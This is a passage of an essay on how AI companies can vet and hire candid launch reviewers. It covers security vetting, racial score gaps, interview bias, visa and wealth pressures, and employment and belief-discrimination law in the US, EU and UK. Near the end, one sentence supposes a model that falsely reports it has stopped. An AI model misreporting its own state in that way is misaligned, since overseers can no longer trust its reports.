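Vetting can also give people a reason to hide problems. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed his mental illness from the airline deliberately crashed a plane, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators thought he had probably feared losing his right to fly, and pointed to the financial consequences for pilots who lose it. One case can't show how often vetting has this effect, and abolishing medical checks would hardly make flying safer.

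It does suggest that an employer should consider what people stand to lose by disclosing a problem. An AI company would want a reviewer to say so if she is too exhausted to read test logs properly or has doubts about something she approved last month. She is less likely to admit this if she would lose her access and her salary. The company could move her to other work on full pay while it looks into the problem.

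### Security vetting of AI staff

The US government now offers to help AI companies vet their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't define what the vetting should look for or mention whistleblowers or people who object to a launch.

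Security vetting generally looks for foreign influence, debts and other things that could make someone vulnerable to pressure. AI companies have reason to want this, since much of what OpenAI staff warned their leaders about was theft of secrets. But vetting doesn't measure candour or willingness to halt, and it could count against candidates who have these qualities. A vetter might treat a candidate's past complaint to a regulator as a sign that she would leak secrets. The memorandum doesn't require this or prevent it.

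Another passage in the memorandum asks agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This applies to companies and systems already in use, not to a reviewer who delays the release of a new model, but a vetter who asks broadly about "interference" might not make the distinction. A company that accepts government help could ask for written criteria under which internal objections and lawful reports to regulators don't count against a candidate.

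The recent public argument has been about nationality. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to release Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

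Homeland Security News Wire argues for published rules based on the risk of each kind of access, with vetting to let foreign staff keep working. Access matters as much as character for a launch reviewer. A foreign reviewer at Anthropic could not have examined either model during those weeks, even if her judgement was excellent. If her access later depended on a government's goodwill, she might also hesitate to object to a launch that the government wanted.

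## Fairness and the law

Hiring tests can exclude people less visibly than an explicit rule does, such as one that takes away a foreign reviewer's access to a model because of her nationality. This can happen, for example, when one group scores lower on average, or when interviewers mistake a way of speaking for a lack of candour. Employment law limits some of this and bans a few tests outright.

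### Gaps in average scores

Sackett and colleagues' table comparing selection methods also gives the average gap between white and Black Americans' scores, in standard deviations. The last two columns below show how each gap would affect pass rates if both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread and everyone faced the same cut-off.

| Method | Gap | Black candidates who pass if 50% of white candidates do | If 10% of white candidates do |
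|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test | .10 | 46% | 8.4% |
| Structured interview | .23 | 41% | 6.5% |
| Situational judgement test | .34 to .39 | 35% to 37% | 4.7% to 5.2% |
| Work sample | .67 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Cognitive ability test | .79 | 21% | 1.9% |

Assuming scores are normally distributed, if half of white candidates pass a structured interview, 41% of Black candidates would pass. Their average score is .23 standard deviations lower. On a work sample that half of white candidates pass, the gap is .67 standard deviations and 25% of Black candidates would pass.

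Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a group's pass rate suggests adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The interview narrowly meets this threshold at the lower cut-off, where the ratio is 82% (41/50), but not at the higher one, where it is 65%. A company that rejects nearly all candidates can therefore have adverse impact even if its interview is well structured. The work sample fails the rule at both cut-offs.

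The rows are not strictly comparable, because the table mixes figures from applicants, current staff and samples of unclear type. Range restriction usually makes the gap among staff smaller than the gap among applicants. Herde (2020), in *Subgroup differences in situational judgment test scores*, a study of 37,530 people, reports a gap of .66 among applicants and .38 among staff. For work samples, *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection* found a gap of .73 among applicants, close to the .67 in the table. Sackett and colleagues leave out other ethnic groups because many methods lack detailed data on them, as their earlier paper explains.

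*The relationship between cognitive-ability saturation and subgroup mean differences* reports that the more closely a selection method's scores track cognitive ability, the larger the gaps between racial and ethnic groups' average scores tend to be. Across methods, the correlation was .84 for Black-white gaps and .95 for Hispanic-white gaps. A launch-review exercise with hundreds of pages of logs will probably produce a large gap for this reason. Reading logs is part of the job, but working out complicated instructions under time pressure may not be, so an employer could simplify the instructions and allow more time without making the exercise less like the work.

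These figures are for test scores and don't show whether one group is more candid or more willing to halt a launch. US law has banned separate cut-offs for each race since 1991, so an employer that finds a gap has to change its screening methods or how much each one counts. Leaving out the cognitive test is the easiest change, since a combination of other methods predicts job performance almost as well without it.

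### Mistaking manner for candour

When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, the most common answer was that liars avoid eye contact. But laboratory studies have found almost no difference in eye contact between people who are lying and people who are telling the truth. An interviewer who scores candour partly on eye contact adds error, and much of that error will affect the scores of particular groups.

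Autistic candidates are one such group. In an experiment by Lim, Young and Brewer (2022), observers watched videos of autistic and non-autistic adults telling the truth, and rated the autistic adults as more deceptive and less credible. Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017) found that people formed worse first impressions of autistic adults than of others from short recordings and photographs. The difference disappeared when people read transcripts of the same adults' speech.

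Neither experiment was a job interview, and a first impression may fade over an hour. Still, the transcript result suggests a check that a company that already transcribes its interviews could add at little extra cost. A second rater could score candour from the text alone, and the company could then see whether candidates score lower with raters who can see them. Scoring from text would also reduce the advantage of people who look sincere.

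Choosing people by diagnosis is a poor way to find candour, even when the stereotype is flattering. Some autistic people describe themselves as unusually direct, and a company might favour them for that, but a direct manner of speaking is not the same as candour.

Norms for speaking to superiors differ between countries. Noort and colleagues found that junior crew gave fewer warnings at airlines from countries where people more readily accept unequal power. A candidate who learned to work in such a country may say she asked her director whether "we might look at the third result again", and an interviewer used to blunter speech could miss that she was objecting. It is better to score whether and how soon the bad news reached someone who could act on it.

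However, a hint is sometimes not enough. If the head of product doesn't realise that the reviewer has objected, the launch will go ahead. An employer can reasonably require a plain written objection, as long as it tells every candidate so before the exercise. The exercise then measures whether candidates can object plainly when asked, rather than whether they grew up doing so.

### Who can afford to object

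Whether and how a candidate objected in the past depends partly on how safe it was to object. Suppose two engineers notice the same flaw. One is a citizen with two years' salary in the bank and complains to the chief executive. The other has an H-1B visa, which ties her right to stay in the United States to an employer. If she loses her job, she normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. She tells her manager privately and drops the matter when he disagrees.

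The first engineer has the better interview story. He may also be more willing to halt a launch, but an interviewer can't tell from one story each, because he risked an awkward meeting while the second engineer risked her home. Asking about immigration status to allow for this difference could lead to a claim of national-origin discrimination. It is safer to ask every candidate, "What would you have risked by taking this further?" and let them decide how much of their circumstances to reveal.

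An employer might reply that it needs people who will object, whatever keeps others silent. If a visa makes a candidate less likely to stop a launch, marking her down may be accurate, though unfair. But the employer controls much of the risk she faces. It can sponsor permanent residence early, or promise a long period of paid notice to anyone it dismisses after they object. Her old job offered no such protection, so her conduct there is a weak guide to how she would act with it.

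Anthropic's question about its stock falling to zero can favour wealthier candidates. A candidate who made $5 million at an earlier start-up can say calmly that she would accept the loss. Somebody who supports her parents and owes $200,000 may care just as much about safety but find it harder to say so. The wealthy candidate's answer also predicts less than it seems to, because she has never had to choose between safety and something she needs.

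In the US, a question that favours wealthy candidates could also lower Black candidates' pass rate. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances put median wealth at about $285,000 for white households and $45,000 for Black ones. Race is a protected characteristic under federal employment law, though wealth is not. No published data show whether Anthropic's question lowers Black candidates' pass rate.

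### Fit and agreement

Employers have long hired for cultural fit, and sociologists have criticised how some employers define it. Lauren Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012) drew on 120 interviews with people involved in hiring at elite US law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and on observation inside one firm. Interviewers at these firms looked for candidates who shared their pastimes, experiences and style, and often gave this more weight than candidates' likely productivity.

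Questions about safety trade-offs are more relevant to an AI company's work than questions about hobbies such as skiing. But a candidate's fit with a company predicts job performance only weakly, even when fit means shared values. Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson's 2005 meta-analysis found that fit between a person and an organisation correlated .44 with job satisfaction and .51 with commitment to the organisation, but only .07 with job performance. Commitment is useful to an employer that wants to keep its staff, but it may not make them better at stopping a launch, and strong attachment to the company could make that harder.

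Critics can argue that interviews like Anthropic's select people who agree with the company, and one candidate thought the interviewer disliked an honest answer about the stock. However, Anthropic reportedly expects candidates to think critically about the company, so someone who praised everything might do badly.

Interviewers may welcome some kinds of disagreement more than others. A candidate who says that Anthropic is moving too fast is criticising it in terms its own staff use. A more revealing test would be how an interviewer marks someone who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated, but who once delayed a medical device for a month over two unexplained readings. That candidate has shown a willingness to halt but disagrees with the company's main belief.

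The company could test this without waiting for such a person to apply. It could write ten pairs of interview transcripts. Both candidates in a pair would handle evidence and pressure in the same way, but one would share the company's views on AI and the other would reject them. Each interviewer would mark one transcript from a pair without knowing the purpose of the test. If the candidates who agree with the company get higher marks, the interviewers are rewarding agreement.

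Uniform opinions among reviewers could also weaken their reviews. Suppose two reviewers each stop 80% of unsafe launches, and either can halt a launch alone. Together they will stop 96% if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% if they always miss the same dangers. People with similar views about AI won't miss all the same dangers, but a company that selects for those views has reason to check whether its reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

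### US law on adverse impact

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a certain level of education or a pass in an internal test for jobs in its best-paid departments, because the policy disadvantaged racial minorities. An employer could therefore break the law without intending to discriminate.

National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains how a disparate impact claim works under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The applicant must first identify a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is, in the statute's words, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

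That last step could cause trouble for a launch-review exercise. An applicant's lawyer might point out that structured interviews have a smaller racial gap than work samples (.23 against .67) and a higher average validity for overall performance. The company could reply that an interview doesn't show whether a candidate can find a fault in a log file and is easier to rehearse for. That reply would be stronger if the company had its own evidence that the exercise adds something.

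The law on disparate impact has not changed since April 2025, but the government has largely stopped enforcing it. President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability on 23 April 2025. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close most pending investigations of claims based only on disparate impact. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*, the agency was to give those applicants letters allowing them to sue on their own. A rejected candidate can still go to court, but will normally have to pay for the case or find a lawyer who will take it on.

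In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on selection tests rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII to the extent that they allow liability for a test's effects alone. The opinion, which does not bind courts, treats common procedures such as aptitude tests as presumptively job-related.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures date from 1978 and tell employers how to detect adverse impact and show that a test is valid. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, on 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a rule for review that would withdraw most of the agency's version of the guidelines. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, though such dates often slip.

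National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that withdrawing the guidelines would remove a safe harbour for employers that had validated their tests as the guidelines describe, while leaving those employers open to claims. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) makes a similar point about the EEOC's October 2026 decision to withdraw its advice on criminal records, after which private applicants can still sue.

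An employer would be making a mistake if it stopped collecting figures on race and sex to protect itself. Federal agencies now say that such figures can help prove intentional discrimination, which the EEOC has made its priority. A large gap that an employer can't explain could therefore support a more serious accusation than before.

### Medical tests and lie detectors

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from giving medical examinations, or asking about disability, before they make a job offer. After an offer, they may require an examination if they require it of everyone entering that kind of job. A personality test can count as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a chain of rental shops had given the MMPI, a long psychological questionnaire, to employees seeking promotion. The company said it used the answers to assess traits relevant to work,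 but a federal appeals court held that the test was a medical examination because its designers had intended it, at least in part, to reveal mental illness.

Most questionnaires on Honesty-Humility or conscientiousness were not designed to diagnose anything, so they probably fall outside that ruling. The tests for psychopathic or narcissistic traits that Althaus and Baumann hoped for would be much riskier, and a brain scan would be even riskier. A company that wanted to use either would have to wait until after it had made a job offer. If the result then revealed a disability, the company would generally have to show that its reason for withdrawing the offer was job-related and necessary.

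Another federal law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, stops most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test. It covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices. There are exceptions for security firms, some drug companies and certain investigations of losses. An AI system that analysed candidates' voices and labelled them honest or dishonest could well count as a similar device. The Act doesn't cover written integrity tests.

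Massachusetts defines lie detectors more broadly, to include written examinations. In 2024 a federal judge there let a rejected applicant proceed with a claim against the pharmacy chain CVS, which he alleged had used AI in video interviews to assess candidates' integrity from cues such as facial expressions. The judge had not decided whether the claim was true, but the case shows that a company can face a lie-detector claim even if none of the products it buys is called a lie detector.

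### When AI helps to choose

US rules on AI in hiring come mostly from states and cities. In New York City, employers can use an automated tool that substantially assists their hiring decisions only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, and they must notify candidates. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in hiring since January 2026 and requires employers to tell applicants when they use it. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years.

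Anthropic's use of Claude to transcribe interviews probably falls outside the strictest of these rules, since the company says Claude doesn't make hiring decisions. If Claude began to score candidates' candour and interviewers usually followed its scores, those rules might apply even if a person signed each decision.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance applies the ban to recruitment. The ban could cover a product that infers dishonesty from signs of shame or embarrassment, even though honesty isn't an emotion, because the product would have to infer those emotions first. Analysing a written transcript falls outside the ban because the text is not biometric data.

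The Act also classes AI systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, check the data and keep technical documentation, while employers must arrange human oversight and tell candidates about the system. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. They do not apply to interviews conducted and scored entirely by people.

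### Beliefs about AI risk

In Britain, a company that rejects people for their views on AI could face a claim of belief discrimination. Irwin Mitchell's *Understanding protected beliefs* points out that the Equality Act 2010 covers job applicants as well as staff, and covers a lack of belief too. The tests come from a case called *Grainger*. As Mondaq's *Political Beliefs At Work* lists them, a belief must

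- be genuinely held
- be more than an opinion based on the information now available
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour
- have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

No British tribunal is known to have ruled on a belief about AI risk. The closest analogy is *Grainger*, where the appeal tribunal protected a deeply held belief that humanity has a duty to act on catastrophic climate change, according to Personnel Today's *Belief discrimination*. A belief that people have a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe looks similar, but an estimate that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone build a weapon does not, because further tests could change it. Cintra's *The AI Conscientious Objector*, a commercial blog post, raises the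 question of whether opposition to AI could qualify for protection, but the answer would depend on the person and the exact belief.

Calling such a belief political would not remove the protection. Solicitors Journal's *University of Bristol v Dr David Miller* reports a 2026 appeal decision that political beliefs can qualify if they meet the same tests. The university had dismissed a professor after he expressed anti-Zionist views. The appeal tribunal upheld the finding of discrimination and agreed that a lesser sanction, such as a warning, could have met the university's legitimate concerns.

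Mondaq's *UK: Balancing Protected Beliefs* describes a hiring case that shows where an interviewer could go wrong. Touchstone, a mental health charity, offered a job to a Mr Ngole, then withdrew the offer after finding news stories about Facebook posts in which he had called homosexuality a sin. It later met him to ask whether he could embrace its values, and confirmed the withdrawal. The first tribunal ruled that the initial withdrawal was direct discrimination because the charity had acted on the belief without asking anything further, but it accepted the later decision. The appeal tribunal found that the first tribunal had not examined the charity's reasons for each decision closely enough.

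An AI company would be safer asking what a candidate would do with three unexplained test failures than asking whether she believes AI could end humanity. British law allows an employer to require a belief where the job truly needs it and the requirement is proportionate, but a company would struggle to show that only people who fear extinction can notice when a model falsely reports that it has stopped.

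EU law bans employment discrimination based on religion or belief, including in hiring. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as covering philosophical beliefs but not political opinions as such, though some member states protect those too. It is unsettled whether a view on AI risk would count as a philosophical belief.

### What an employer has to be able to show

A company that screens for judgement needs a documented link between the test and the job. The 1978 guidelines let an employer defend a test by showing that it is a representative sample of the work, but not if the employer presents it as a measure of a general trait such as personality or judgement. A test of a general trait needs other evidence, usually the kind of follow-up study that AI companies lack. A company would therefore do better to present its exercise as a sample of launch reviews. It should keep the job description,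 a list of past launch decisions and notes on how each part of the exercise matches them. This is still worth doing if the guidelines are withdrawn, because a court will probably ask for something similar.

Scores also have to be consistent. The company should be able to produce the questions, the scale and the marks each rater gave before discussing the candidate with the others. If it rejects a candidate as "not aligned with our values", it should be able to point to what the candidate said and the part of the scale that the answer failed to meet. Otherwise it can't show that it treated similar answers alike.

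Candidates with disabilities may need changes to the process. One might ask to receive questions in writing, or to have the actor in the launch exercise send messages instead of phoning. The company should first check whether the job requires what the candidate wants changed. If reviewers mostly argue with launch teams by chat, a phone call isn't essential. Sending questions in advance is a harder case because it also gives candidates time to rehearse. The company could give everyone the topics and format beforehand and reveal the new facts only on the day.

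Finally, the company needs a record of who passed each stage, by group. Small numbers will make this record hard to interpret. If 20 of 100 white candidates pass and 2 of 20 Black candidates do, the second rate is half the first, far below the four-fifths threshold. But even if each Black candidate also had a 20% chance of passing, two or fewer of the 20 would pass about one time in five. The company should combine several years of results for the same test before it concludes that there is or isn't a real gap.

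Federal reporting doesn't show how many candidates an employer's culture interview turned away, because the EEOC's annual workforce report counts only people in jobs, by job category, race and sex. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reports that the EEOC sent a rule ending that report for review in November 2026, and advises employers to keep their demographic records anyway.
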